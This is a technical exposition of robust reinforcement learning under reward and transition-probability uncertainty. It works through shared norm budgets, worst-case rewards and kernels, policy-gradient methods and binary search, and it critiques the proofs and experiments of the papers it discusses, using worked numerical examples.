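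The formula is simple partly because it lets the adversary choose tables whose probabilities do not sum to 1. If every state has a value of 10, no valid change to the dynamics can do harm, but the penalty is still positive. The budgets must also be small. To guarantee that the recursion converges with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 states, $\alpha_P(s)$ must be below 0.011. The proof that the resulting policy is optimal sets another limit, whose meaning Derman and colleagues call unclear. This limit is the smallest transition probability from $s$, which keeps the altered probabilities from becoming negative. In a grid world where the agent can move only to neighbouring cells, the limit is zero, so the proof covers no change to the dynamics.

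### A policy player and a cost player

Policy entropy and the regularizers from Derman and colleagues work state by state, but a penalty on the full table of visits can imply a global adversary. If the penalty is $\tau$ times the KL divergence between the agent's visits $d$ and a reference table $d_0$, both scaled to sum to 1, Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst cuts are $\tau\log(d(s,a)/d_0(s,a))$. These cuts depend on how often the agent reaches each state. For example, an agent might meet one fork on nine trips out of ten and another on the tenth, and choose evenly at both. With the squared penalty from the two-route example, it faces cuts of 0.45 at the busy fork and 0.05 at the quiet one.

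Derman and colleagues object that penalizing visits rules out the usual state-by-state planning methods. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) offer an alternative in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. They show that an agent can optimize any convex objective over its visits by playing a game, in which a policy player repeatedly solves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem and a cost player changes the reward between rounds. For a return with penalty $\Omega$, a simple version works as follows:

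1. Start with any policy and record its visits.
2. Average the visits of all the policies so far to get $\bar d$.
3. Let the cost player set the reward to $r - \nabla\Omega(\bar d)$.
4. Find the best policy for this reward, record its visits, and return to step 2.

After the last round, the agent uses the stochastic policy whose visits are $\bar d$.

Step 3 is the adversary's best move against the average policy. In the two-route example with the squared penalty, suppose the agent starts with A. The adversary cuts A's reward by 1, leaving 0 for A and 0.9 for B, so the agent takes B. The average policy now splits evenly between the routes, so the adversary cuts each reward by 0.5. This leaves 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and the agent returns to A. After that, the agent takes A whenever the average share of A is below 0.55 and B whenever it is above. The individual policies keep switching, but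 the average share of A approaches 0.55, which is optimal. The agent in the previous section also switched completely between A and B, but it ended up with a single route because it kept only its latest policy.

Averaging is necessary because there may be no fixed reward that is enough to produce the right policy. Any fixed reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but the best regularized policy may have to randomize. In the example, the adversary's final rewards are 0.45 on both routes, so choosing A with probability 0.55 earns no more than choosing it with any other probability.

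The guarantee uses regret, as in the work on changing costs. The error in the average visits is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. For the methods that Zahavy and colleagues consider, this error typically falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds. When the policy player finds an exact best response in each round, the loop is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an established method for convex optimization. The policy player can also make a single learning update per round, so the agent does not have to solve a complete planning problem before the reward changes.

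The loop also works when the adversary has a fixed budget for changing rewards. The objective is then the worst-case return, and its gradient is the worst reward table the budget allows against the average visits. A slight change in visits can change this table abruptly, for example when the adversary moves its whole reward cut from A to B. For games with a finite list of cost tables, Zahavy and colleagues pair the policy player with a cost player that uses mirror descent to shift the costs gradually. In 2023, other researchers derived an explicit penalty on visits for a reward budget shared by all states.

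This cost player depends on how often the agent visits each state, whereas the adversary behind policy entropy uses only the action probabilities, which come straight from the policy. Visits are hard to estimate in a large environment because they depend on everything that happens before the agent reaches a state. Zahavy and colleagues' analysis of how much data the method needs assumes that the visits are known. With the learning algorithm UCRL2 as the policy player, the amount of data grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ for a target error of $\epsilon$. Estimating each policy's visits from new runs would raise this to $1/\epsilon^3$. The researchers conjecture that learning the dynamics from old runs, and then calculating the visits from those dynamics, would avoid the increase.

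## 2023 and 2024: one reward budget shared by all states

Zahavy and colleagues' game can train an agent against a reward budget shared by all states, but it gives no formula for the harm the adversary can do. Gadot and colleagues derived one in 2023 for budgets that limit the overall size of the reward changes, and published it at AAAI in 2024. They assume that the dynamics are fixed and only the reward is uncertain. This may be true for a route planner with a reliable map but uncertain travel costs, or for an agent whose reward comes from a model trained on human preferences.

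### The worst reward for a given policy

Let $R_0$ be the table of nominal rewards. The adversary may subtract any table of cuts $\delta$ whose $p$-norm is at most $\alpha$:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{s,a} |\delta(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \alpha.$$

The sum runs over all states and actions, so $\alpha$ is a single budget for the whole problem. The exponent $p$, which is at least 1, determines how cuts to different rewards combine. With $p=1$, the budget used is the sum of the cuts. With $p=2$, it is the square root of the sum of their squares, so cutting one reward by 0.3 and another by 0.4 uses a budget of 0.5.

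The worst cuts for a policy with visits $d$ follow from Hölder's inequality:

1. The cuts lower the return by $\langle d,\delta\rangle$, so the adversary wants to make this as large as possible.
2. Hölder's inequality gives $\langle d,\delta\rangle \le \|d\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p \le \alpha\|d\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. No cuts within the budget can do more harm than this.
3. The first of these inequalities becomes an equality if $\delta^p$ is proportional to $d^q$. This makes $\delta$ proportional to $d^{q/p}$, which is the same as $d^{q-1}$.
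4. The $p$-norm of $d^{q-1}$ is $\|d\|_q^{q-1}$. Dividing by this number and multiplying by $\alpha$ therefore uses up the budget exactly.

The worst reward and the worst-case return are then

$$R_{\text{worst}}(s,a) = R_0(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{d(s,a)}{\|d\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \min_{R}\,\langle d,R\rangle = \langle d,R_0\rangle - \alpha\,\|d\|_q.$$

So the shared budget acts as a regularizer on how often the agent visits each state. By the conjugacy argument in the previous section, the worst-case reward cuts are $\alpha$ times the regularizer's gradient.

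For $p=2$, the adversary cuts each reward in proportion to how often the agent collects it. As $p$ falls toward 1, the power $q-1$ grows without limit, so differences in visits have a larger effect on the cuts. At $p=1$, the adversary puts the whole budget on the most visited state-action pair, or divides it among any that tie. As $p$ grows, the cuts become more equal. At $p=\infty$, each pair has its own budget instead of sharing one, so the adversary cuts every reward by $\alpha$ and every policy loses the same amount.

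If visits are scaled to sum to 1, so that losses are per step, an agent that always visits the same state-action pair loses $\alpha$ for any $p$. An agent that divides its visits evenly among $N$ pairs loses $\alpha/N^{1/p}$. With 100 pairs, that is $\alpha/100$ for $p=1$ and $\alpha/10$ for $p=2$, but still $\alpha$ for $p=\infty$. Gadot and colleagues compare the term $-\alpha\|d\|_q$ to an entropy because, for finite $p$, it favors spreading visits.

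The agent cannot always avoid being predictable. Suppose it has only one action in each state of the process from the first section, which has a good and a bad state. With $p=2$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary cuts the rewards in the start, good and bad states by about 0.080, 0.058 and 0.014. The largest cut falls on the start state, which the agent cannot avoid. The total loss is 0.66, compared with 1 if the adversary could cut every reward by 0.1.

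Gadot and colleagues account for a planner trusting some rewards more than others by putting weights $w(s,a)$ inside the norm, so that changing a reward with a larger weight uses more of the budget. The loss becomes $\alpha\|\hat d\|_q$ with $\hat d = d/w^{1/p}$, and the worst cuts are $\alpha(\hat d/\|\hat d\|_q)^{q-1}/w^{1/p}$. The paper's appendix omits the final division by $w^{1/p}$ from its formula for the cuts, so the resulting cuts can exceed the budget, but its formula for the loss is correct. Every weight must be positive, since a weight of zero would let the adversary cut that reward without limit.

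### The two routes under a shared norm budget

Suppose again that routes A and B have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and that the agent takes A with probability $x$. With $p=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the worst-case return is

$$0.9 + 0.1x - 0.5\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{2x-1}{\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2}} = 0.2,$$

and the solution is $x=4/7$. The visits are then $4/7$ and $3/7$, and their 2-norm is $5/7$. The adversary therefore cuts A by $0.5 \times 4/5 = 0.4$ and B by $0.5\times 3/5 = 0.3$, which leaves both routes worth 0.6. If the agent always took A, the adversary would spend the whole budget there and leave it with 0.5.

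The best policy depends on $p$ even when $\alpha$ stays at 0.5:

| $p$ | Best probability of A | Cut to A | Cut to B | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.495 | 0.395 | 0.505 |
| $\infty$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The guarantee falls because the same $\alpha$ allows more damage when $p$ is larger, so budgets with different exponents are not directly comparable. At $p=1$ the agent visits both routes equally, and every division of the 0.5 between them does the same harm to that policy. But only cutting A by 0.30 and B by 0.20 leaves the agent unable to do better by changing its policy. These are also the average cuts under the adversary's best mixture in the 2003 game, which cuts A by the full 0.5 with probability 0.6. The even split that Gadot and colleagues list for ties would leave A worth 0.75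 and B worth 0.65, so the agent would do better by switching to A.

The agent doesn't need to randomize when chance already spreads its visits across enough states, as in the earlier example with 100 forks. With $p=2$, a total budget of 0.5 and $n$ equally likely forks, the loss at a given $x$ is $\sqrt n$ times smaller than with a single fork. With 25 or more forks, the agent should always take A, which guarantees 0.95 when there are 100 forks. The policy for separate budgets, which takes A with probability $4/7$ at every fork, would guarantee only 0.92.

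### Why memory does not help and the order of moves does not matter

An agent facing uncertain rewards does not need to remember what has happened, although one facing uncertain dynamics may. Grand-Clément gives a short proof. The visits of any policy, even one that uses the history, satisfy the balance conditions, so some stationary policy has the same visits. Because the return depends on the policy only through its visits, the two policies have the same return under every reward table, and therefore the same worst case. Gadot and colleagues prove this for convex uncertainty sets. Grand-Clément's proof does not need convexity, provided that the agent cannot see its rewards.

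Convexity does matter for the order of moves. The return $\langle d,R\rangle$ is linear in the visits and linear in the rewards. If both range over convex sets that are closed and bounded, a minimax theorem lets one swap the two operations:

$$\max_\pi \min_{R}\,\langle d^\pi,R\rangle = \min_{R}\max_\pi\,\langle d^\pi,R\rangle.$$

In the two-route example with $p=2$, the agent could get no more than 0.6 even if the adversary announced its cuts of 0.4 and 0.3 in advance. Seeing the rewards would not help the agent, as in the first section's example with mixed reward tables.

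Both proofs need fixed dynamics, because two policies with the same visits under one transition kernel may have different visits under another. Gadot and colleagues left shared budgets for the dynamics to future work. *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) took up the problem.

The guarantee also requires the adversary to commit to one reward table. Gadot and colleagues remark that a robust agent can handle rewards that vary over time within the uncertainty set, but the formula does not cover this case. In the earlier process with a good and a bad state, now with $p=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, an adversary that must keep the same cuts does best by taking 0.1 from the start state, and the agent loses 0.53. If the adversary can choose new cuts at every step, it can take 0.1 from the start state on even steps and 0.1 from the good state on odd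 steps, and the agent loses 0.91 in total. To do this, the adversary needs to know only the time step, not the agent's current state.

### Following the gradient of the worst-case return

Gadot and colleagues show that evaluating a fixed policy takes computing time of the same order as it would without an adversary. The method solves the balance conditions that determine how often the policy visits each state, calculates the worst-case reward, and runs the ordinary value recursion with that reward. The adversary chooses its reward cuts for the whole distribution of starting states, so the value computed for a single state is not the worst case for an agent that starts there.

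Finding the best policy is harder. Value iteration normally improves a policy by switching to the best action in each state, but here that switch changes how often the agent visits each state, and therefore the reward it was trying to maximize. At $x=0.55$, for example, A is worth 0.613 and B is worth 0.583 after the adversary's cuts. The agent's guaranteed reward is almost 0.6, which is close to the optimum, and the agent should take A slightly more often. A greedy update would make it always take A, which would lower the guaranteed reward to 0.5.

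If the problem is small and the dynamics are known, a planner can avoid this difficulty by choosing the visits directly. It maximizes $\langle d,R_0\rangle-\alpha\|d\|_q$ subject to the balance conditions, which is a convex problem, and a linear program if $p$ is 1 or infinity. For larger problems, Gadot and colleagues adjust the policy gradually along the gradient of its worst-case return. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the gradient is

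$$\sum_{s} d^\pi(s)\sum_a Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a|s),$$

where $Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ under the worst reward. This is the standard policy gradient with a different reward. A small change in the policy also shifts the adversary's cuts, but they were already the most harmful ones, so a slight shift has no first-order effect on the return. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) had derived the same form for any differentiable function of the visits, with the function's gradient in place of the reward.

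In the two-route example, the gradient depends on the difference between the values of A and B after the cuts. If the agent always takes A, then A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.9, so the agent shifts toward B. With a step size of 1, the probability of A falls from 1 to 0.80, 0.67, 0.61 and 0.58 in four steps, approaching $4/7$, or about 0.571. The agent changes its mix of routes gradually, whereas in the alternating schemes of earlier sections it jumped from one route to the other.

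Gradient methods can get stuck when an objective is not concave, and the worst-case return is not a concave function of the policy. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, showed why this does no harm if the objective is concave in the visits:

1. Let $d$ be the current visits and $d^*$ the optimal ones. Every point on the line between them is also a possible table of visits.
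2. Because the objective is concave in the visits, moving a small fraction of the way toward $d^*$ closes at least that fraction of the gap in return.
3. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, a small change in visits corresponds to a small change in policy.
4. Every suboptimal policy therefore has a direction in which the return improves at first order, so gradient ascent can come to rest only at an optimum.

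The condition in step 3 matters because the gradient weights each state by $d^\pi(s)$. A state the agent never reaches therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, even if better behaviour there would make it worth visiting.

Gadot and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that the gap to the best worst-case return shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps, for every $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ steps, the same as without an adversary. For uncertain dynamics, they cite a bound of order $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 16 instead of 2. They exclude $p=1$ because the penalty then depends only on the most visited pair, so its slope jumps when a different pair becomes the most visited. In the two-route example, the slope of the worst-case return jumps from 0.6 to −0.4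 at the optimum, $x=1/2$.

The proof of the $1/k$ rate has a gap for $p>2$. It needs a limit on how fast the gradient can change, and that rate of change contains terms of the form $d(s,a)^{q-2}$. These terms stay bounded for $p\le 2$, where the exponent is zero or positive, but for $p>2$ the exponent is negative and they grow without limit as the agent stops taking an action. The paper bounds them with an inequality between norms that does not hold for negative exponents. Gradient ascent still cannot get stuck in a false optimum, but proving the $1/k$ rate requires another argument, or a rule that the agent takes every action with some minimum probability.

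For $p=2$, however, the error shrinks faster than $1/k$. Zhang and colleagues prove that it shrinks exponentially if the objective curves downward in every direction the visits can move. The 2-norm penalty curves this way because the visits always have the same sum. In the example above, each of the last few steps cuts the distance from $4/7$ to about a third of what it was.

### The actor-critic algorithm

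For tasks too large for tables, Gadot and colleagues combine three learned functions: a policy $\pi_\theta$, an estimate $Q_\omega$ of the action values, and an estimate $d_\zeta$ of the visits. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the policy the actor and the value estimate the critic. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the nominal environment and collect a batch of transitions, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$.
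2. Adjust the policy along the gradient, using the current action values.
3. Move $Q_\omega(s,a)$ toward the reward after the adversary's cut plus the discounted value of what follows, $r-\alpha\,(d/\|d\|_q)^{q-1}+\gamma\,Q_\omega(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the next action.
4. Update the estimate of the visits.

The agent never has to experience an altered reward, because the formula gives the cuts. Everything except the handling of visits is standard, so most existing algorithms can incorporate the method. The researchers only sketch a proof that the combined procedure converges if the policy changes much more slowly than the two estimates.

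The paper's version of step 2 multiplies the action value by the gradient of $\pi(a|s)$. Likely actions already appear more often in the batch, so the update should use the gradient of $\log\pi(a|s)$, which corrects for this. The large experiments used an existing PPO implementation for the policy, so this error probably did not affect them.

Step 4 has a more serious problem. The extended version of the paper gives the update

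$$d(s) \leftarrow d(s) + \eta\,\big[p_0(s) + \gamma\,d(s') - d(s)\big],$$

where $p_0$ is the starting distribution and $\eta$ the step size. According to the balance conditions, the visits to a state depend on the visits to the states that come before it. This update uses the state that comes after. It settles where

$$d(s) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P^\pi(s'|s)\,d(s'),$$

with $P^\pi(s'|s)$ the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. That is the equation for a value function in which $p_0(s)$ plays the part of the reward, and its solution is generally not the visitation frequency.

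Suppose an agent starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and stays there forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, the correct discounted visit counts are 1 for state 1 and 9 for state 2. The printed update gives 1 and 0, so the adversary would ignore the state where the agent spends nearly all its time. In the process with a good and a bad state, the update gives 4.74 for both, but the correct counts are 3.79 and 0.95.

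The researchers cite a correct proposition for this step. It repeatedly applies the full balance conditions, and the appendix proves convergence with the transition matrix acting in the right direction. The error arises in the version for sampled transitions. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* contains the same update and gives the equation behind it, which sums over next states when it should sum over previous states. The conference version by Gadot and colleagues omits the equation and cites only the proposition.

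One sound way to estimate visits from samples is to stop each run with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, so that the final states occur in proportion to the discounted visits, and then fit a probability model to those states. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) fits such a model by maximum likelihood, and its convergence guarantee includes a term for the error in the estimated visits. Another way is to learn from single transitions in the correct direction. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) studies the expected discounted visits from each state to every other state, and derives a backward equation for them that has no counterpart for value functions. Averaging that equation over the starting states gives the balance conditions. Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating visits because such estimates converge very slowly in large spaces. They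 instead obtain the gradient from an auxiliary game in which one side chooses a reward function, which requires only estimates of ordinary returns.

### An experiment with correlated reward errors

Gadot and colleagues first compared shared and separate budgets on small random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions. Both planners were given the dynamics and the nominal reward, and used the 2-norm. One planner allowed the adversary a separate budget of $\alpha$ in each state, and the other allowed it a single budget of $\alpha$ shared by all states. The researchers then drew 1,000 reward tables from a normal distribution centred on the nominal one, with correlated errors that neither planner had information about. They averaged the lowest 5% of each policy's returns and repeated the test for a range of budgets.

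The shared budget gave better results in the worst 5% of cases and was less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$.

But the test closely resembles the shared-budget objective. If the reward errors are normally distributed with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the return of a policy with visits $d$ is normally distributed too, and the expected average of its worst 5% is

$$\langle d,R_0\rangle - 2.06\,\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma\,d}.$$

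If the errors were independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, this would equal $\langle d,R_0\rangle - 2.06\,\sigma\|d\|_2$, the worst-case return under a shared budget of $2.06\,\sigma$. Apart from sampling error, no planner could then beat one that maximizes this worst-case return on the test. The match is inexact only because the errors are correlated. The experiment therefore confirms that a shared budget suits errors of this kind, but it provides little evidence about other kinds. The paper lists a single random seed, so the experiment may have used only one random problem of each size.

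The formula also helps choose $\alpha$. The ball in the earlier comparison with a cube needed a radius of 11.2 to cover 100 independent reward errors. For the same errors, planning for the average of the worst 5% of returns requires a radius of only 2.06, which doesn't grow with the number of rewards. The first radius is larger because it protects every policy at once, including ones the agent will never use.

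### Mountain Car and Ant

The larger experiments used two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must build up enough speed to reach the top of a hill. In Ant-v3, a simulated four-legged robot must walk forward. Gadot and colleagues compared their method with plain PPO and with domain randomization, which varies the reward during training. They trained each method with ten random seeds and used PPO's tuned settings for all three. The budget $\alpha$ was 0.005 for Mountain Car and 0.05 for Ant.

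They altered the rewards by adding a penalty zone to each task and changing its size after training:

| Task | Condition for the penalty | Penalty per step | Zone in training | Zones in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Size of the action $u$ is at most $z$ | $0.5\,u^2$ | $z=1$ | $z$ from 0 to 2 |
| Ant | Sideways position $y$ is within $z$ of the centre line | $y^2$ | $z=1$ | $z$ from 0 to 4 |

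In both tasks, the new method did better than PPO and domain randomization when the zone differed greatly from the one in training. Domain randomization had the advantage of training on zones of different sizes, while the new method was trained only with the nominal reward.

The new method also outperformed PPO on the nominal reward. Gadot and colleagues point out that regularization can raise average performance, as earlier work had found. Robustness cannot explain this gain, because no policy can beat the optimal nominal policy on the nominal reward. PPO must have stopped short of that optimum, and the penalty on visits may have helped by encouraging the agent to explore. The same benefit could account for part of the new method's lead on altered rewards. Comparing how much each method loses when the zone changes would help separate the two effects, as would comparing the new method with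 other regularizers, such as a bonus for state entropy.

The zones are also a weak substitute for an adversary because the researchers fixed them in advance and applied the same ones to every policy, regardless of which states that policy visited most. An ant that walks along the centre line incurs no penalty, however wide the zone is. In the standard version of Mountain Car, actions lie between −1 and 1. If the researchers kept this limit, the training zone already covered every action, so widening it changed nothing and narrowing it only removed penalties.

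It is also unclear what the method penalized in these tasks. The appendix describes estimating visits from samples with the flawed visitation update, replacing $p_0(s)$ with 1 for the first state of a run and 0 for all others. If the code follows this description, the estimate should be high near the starting states and close to zero elsewhere. The penalty would then mainly discourage the agent from lingering where it began. That could help in both tasks, since the car has to leave the valley floor and the ant has to walk away from its starting point, but it would not protect against an adversary that targets frequently visited states. The experiment on small problems avoids this difficulty because its planners had access to the dynamics and could calculate visits exactly.

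Even with correct estimates, $\alpha$ is hard to interpret in these tasks. When states and actions are continuous, $d$ is a density, and for any finite $p$ the size of its norm depends on the units used for position and speed. A budget of 0.05 therefore does not correspond to a particular drop in reward, although it would in a tabular problem. A direct test of robustness would estimate how often each trained policy visits each state, cut the reward most where that policy goes most often, and measure the remaining return.

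## 2025: one dynamics budget shared by all states

Gadot and colleagues' adversary could change what the agent earned in a state, but not how often the agent visited it. An adversary that changes the transition probabilities affects both. Suppose it lowers the chance of reaching the good state from 0.8 to 0.7 in the process with a good and a bad state. With $\gamma=0.9$, discounted visits to the good state fall from 3.79 to 3.32, those to the bad state rise from 0.95 to 1.42, and the return falls by 0.47.

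Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, prove an identity that shows where the difficulty lies. Let $\hat P$ be the nominal kernel and $v$ the policy's value function under it. Replacing $\hat P$ with another kernel $P$ lowers the return by

$$\gamma\sum_{s,a} d_P(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big]\,v(s').$$

The inner sum is the value the agent loses by landing in worse states. The outer sum weights this loss by visits, as with reward cuts, but $d_P$ counts visits under the altered kernel. Because every change the adversary makes to the kernel also changes the visits, it cannot allocate its budget using a fixed table of visits.

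Finding the worst kernel is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. In February 2025, Kumar and colleagues showed that the problem has much more structure when the budget limits only the overall size of the changes.

### The worst kernel

The uncertainty set contains every kernel $P$ with $\|P-\hat P\|_p\le\beta$, where the norm runs over all states, actions and next states. The probabilities for each state-action pair must still sum to 1. Kumar and colleagues find the worst kernel in three steps:

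1. For any allowed kernel, let $b(s,a)$ be the size of the change to the distribution for that pair. These sizes satisfy $\|b\|_p\le\beta$. The shared budget is therefore a union of uncertainty sets with separate budgets, one for each way of dividing $\beta$ among the pairs.
2. Once the adversary has chosen $b$, it faces separate budgets. Earlier work had shown that the worst kernel is then $\hat P-bk^\top$, which means that the probability of moving from $(s,a)$ to $s'$ falls by $b(s,a)\,k(s')$. The entries of $k$ sum to zero, and its $p$-norm is at most 1.
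3. The change $bk^\top$ is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column and a row. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result for such changes, gives the new return without recalculating the visits.

The same $k$ applies to every pair because the value of a next state doesn't depend on where the agent came from. The adversary always aims to move probability from high-value states to low-value ones. The vector $b$ specifies where it uses the budget, and $k$ specifies which next states lose probability.

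The lost return is the largest value, over all allowed $b$ and $k$, of

$$\frac{\gamma\,\langle d,b\rangle\,\langle k,v\rangle}{1+\gamma\,\langle k,v_b\rangle}.$$

In the numerator, $\langle d,b\rangle$ is how much altered probability the agent meets on its nominal path, and $\langle k,v\rangle$ is how much value the agent loses per unit of altered probability. In the denominator, $v_b(s)$ is how much altered probability the agent would meet if it started from $s$. If the adversary sends the agent to states from which it will meet more, the denominator falls below 1 and the damage compounds. Sending the agent away from those states raises the denominator above 1, which reduces the damage.

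For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step while working and 0 while broken. It starts out working, keeps working with probability 0.9 at each step, and is repaired with probability 0.5 when broken. With $\gamma=0.9$, it makes 8.59 discounted visits to the working state and 1.41 to the broken one, so the return is 8.59. With $p=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the worst kernel lowers the chance of continuing to work from 0.9 to 0.832 and the chance of repair from 0.5 to 0.481, which reduces the return by 0.805. The adversary uses most of its budget on the working state, but its attack makes the machine work less often, so the denominator is 1.07.

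### The approximation for small budgets

A simpler formula follows from Kumar and colleagues' lemma, although it is a derivation from the lemma and not one of their results. When $\beta$ is small, so is $v_b$, and the denominator is close to 1. Setting it to 1 separates the two choices:

- Choosing $b$ to maximize $\langle d,b\rangle$ is the same problem as choosing reward cuts in the previous section. The maximum is $\beta\|d\|_q$, with $b$ proportional to $d^{q-1}$.
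- Choosing $k$ to maximize $\langle k,v\rangle$ gives $\sigma_q(v)=\min_\omega\|v-\omega\mathbf 1\|_q$, the distance from $v$ to the nearest constant. This measures how much the values of the states differ.

The result is

$$\text{lost return}\ \approx\ \gamma\,\beta\,\|d\|_q\,\sigma_q(v).$$

For the machine, the approximation gives 0.866 instead of 0.805. With $\beta=0.01$ the error is less than 1%. The approximation also puts slightly too little of the budget on repairs, because it uses nominal visits and the attack makes the machine spend more time broken.

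For rewards, the agent's penalty under the shared budget was $\alpha\|d\|_q$. The new factor $\sigma_q(v)$ means that, besides spreading its visits, the agent can defend itself by choosing a policy under which where it ends up matters less. The penalty depends on the rewards through $v$, so a regularizer that ignores rewards cannot capture it. Ashlag and colleagues prove a general form of this result.

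In this formula, visits alone decide where the adversary spends its budget, because it can move probability between any two next states from anywhere. Most real problems are more restricted. If impossible transitions must stay impossible, the same first-order calculation gives

$$\gamma\,\beta\,\Big(\sum_{s,a}\big[d(s,a)\,\sigma_{sa}\big]^q\Big)^{1/q},$$

where $\sigma_{sa}$ measures the differences in value only among the next states that can follow $(s,a)$. The adversary then favours pairs that the agent visits often and from which good and bad outcomes differ. A pair with eight visits and a spread of 0.1 attracts less of the budget than one with two visits and a spread of 1.

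In the two-route example, suppose each route ends in arrival, worth 2, or a breakdown, worth 0, with a 0.5 chance of arrival on A and 0.45 on B. The routes are then worth 1.0 and 0.9, as before. Without discounting, a budget of 0.354 with $p=2$ has the same effect as the earlier reward budget of 0.5. The agent again does best by taking A with probability $4/7$, and the adversary lowers the chance of arrival to 0.3 on both routes, making each worth 0.6. The approximation is exact here because the agent makes only one trip, so the effects of the changes cannot compound.

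### Evaluating a policy by binary search

For larger budgets, the adversary has to choose $b$ and $k$ together. Kumar and colleagues turn the fraction into a series of simpler problems. A candidate loss $\lambda$ is achievable if some allowed $b$ and $k$ make the fraction at least $\lambda$. Multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, turns this into the condition $F(\lambda)\ge\lambda$, where

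$$F(\lambda)=\max_{b,k}\ \gamma\big[\langle d,b\rangle\langle k,v\rangle-\lambda\,\langle k,v_b\rangle\big].$$

The true loss $\lambda^*$ is the point where $F(\lambda)=\lambda$. $F(\lambda)$ exceeds $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below $\lambda^*$. The lemma in the main text prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the algorithm and the proof in the appendix have it right. With rewards between 0 and 1, the search runs as follows:

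1. Start with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of $1/(1-\gamma)$.
2. Calculate $F$ at the midpoint $\lambda$.
3. If $F(\lambda)>\lambda$, make $\lambda$ the new lower limit. Otherwise make it the new upper limit. Return to step 2.

For the machine, the search tries $\lambda=5$, 2.5 and 1.25. All three are too high, because $F$ is smaller than $\lambda$ each time, at 0.73, 0.72 and 0.78. The next value, 0.625, is too low, because $F$ is 0.82. The search then converges to 0.805. Each step halves the range, and 20 steps find the loss to within 0.00001. At $\lambda=0$, $F$ equals the small-budget approximation.

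Each step still requires maximizing over $b$ and $k$. For $p=2$, the best $k$ has a formula, which leaves maximizing $\|Eb\|_2$ for a known matrix $E$ that depends on $\lambda$. If $b$ could have negative entries, the best $b$ would be the leading eigenvector of $E^\top E$, but Kumar and colleagues require the entries to be non-negative because they are sizes. Their spectral step computes all the eigenvectors, sets the negative entries of each to zero, rescales the results and picks the one with the best score. They prove that trimming the leading eigenvector in this way achieves at least half the maximum of $\|Eb\|_2^2$, or about 71% of the maximum of $\|Eb\|_2$.

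They compared the step with two alternatives on random matrices. The table shows the value each method reached (higher is better) and how long it took.

| Matrix size | 10,000 random vectors | Spectral step | Numerical optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.95 (0.31 s) | 16.44 (0.001 s) | 17.19 (0.28 s) |
| 300 | 19.32 (0.57 s) | 28.58 (0.012 s) | 29.73 (8.2 s) |
| 1,000 | 33.91 (1.4 s) | 51.64 (0.17 s) | 54.25 (314 s) |

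The restriction to non-negative entries is unnecessary. If $b$ has entries of both signs, $\hat P-bk^\top$ still lies within the shared budget, so allowing such a $b$ cannot increase the worst loss. Dropping the restriction may raise $F$ at some values of $\lambda$, but $F(\lambda)$ still equals $\lambda$ at the same point. A planner can therefore use $\beta$ times the largest singular value of $E$, which standard software computes quickly, and the search finds the exact loss for $p=2$.

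When $p=1$, the fraction is largest for a fixed $k$ if the adversary uses its whole budget on one state-action pair, and largest for a fixed $b$ if $k$ involves only two next states. The worst kernel therefore moves a probability of $\beta/2$ from one next state to another at a single state-action pair, and a planner can try every combination. The printed formula for $F$ is wrong in this case because it subtracts the average, rather than the midpoint between the largest and smallest values, from a list of numbers. This error can nearly double the estimated loss.

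### Experiments and the size of the budget

Kumar and colleagues tested policy evaluation on randomly generated problems with eight actions and up to 128 states, using $p=2$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=0.01$. They gave four methods the same computing time and compared the losses they found:

- binary search with the spectral step
- a standard local optimizer applied to the formula for the lost return
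- random choices of $b$ and $k$
- random kernels from the uncertainty set

Binary search found much larger losses than either kind of random sampling. The local optimizer did slightly better on average, but it sometimes got stuck at a poor solution.

Random sampling is a weak baseline in a problem with more than 100,000 transition probabilities. The comparison also leaves out the small-budget approximation, which needs no search. In random problems of this size, the agent probably visits states fairly evenly, which would make the denominator very close to 1 and the approximation almost exact.

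The method assumes that the budget is too small to make any probability negative. This limits $\beta$ to roughly the smallest transition probability in the model, which is at most 1 divided by the number of states. With 128 states, the limit is at most 0.0078, so the largest experiments broke the assumption. The effect was probably small, because the worst kernel spreads its changes over many transitions.

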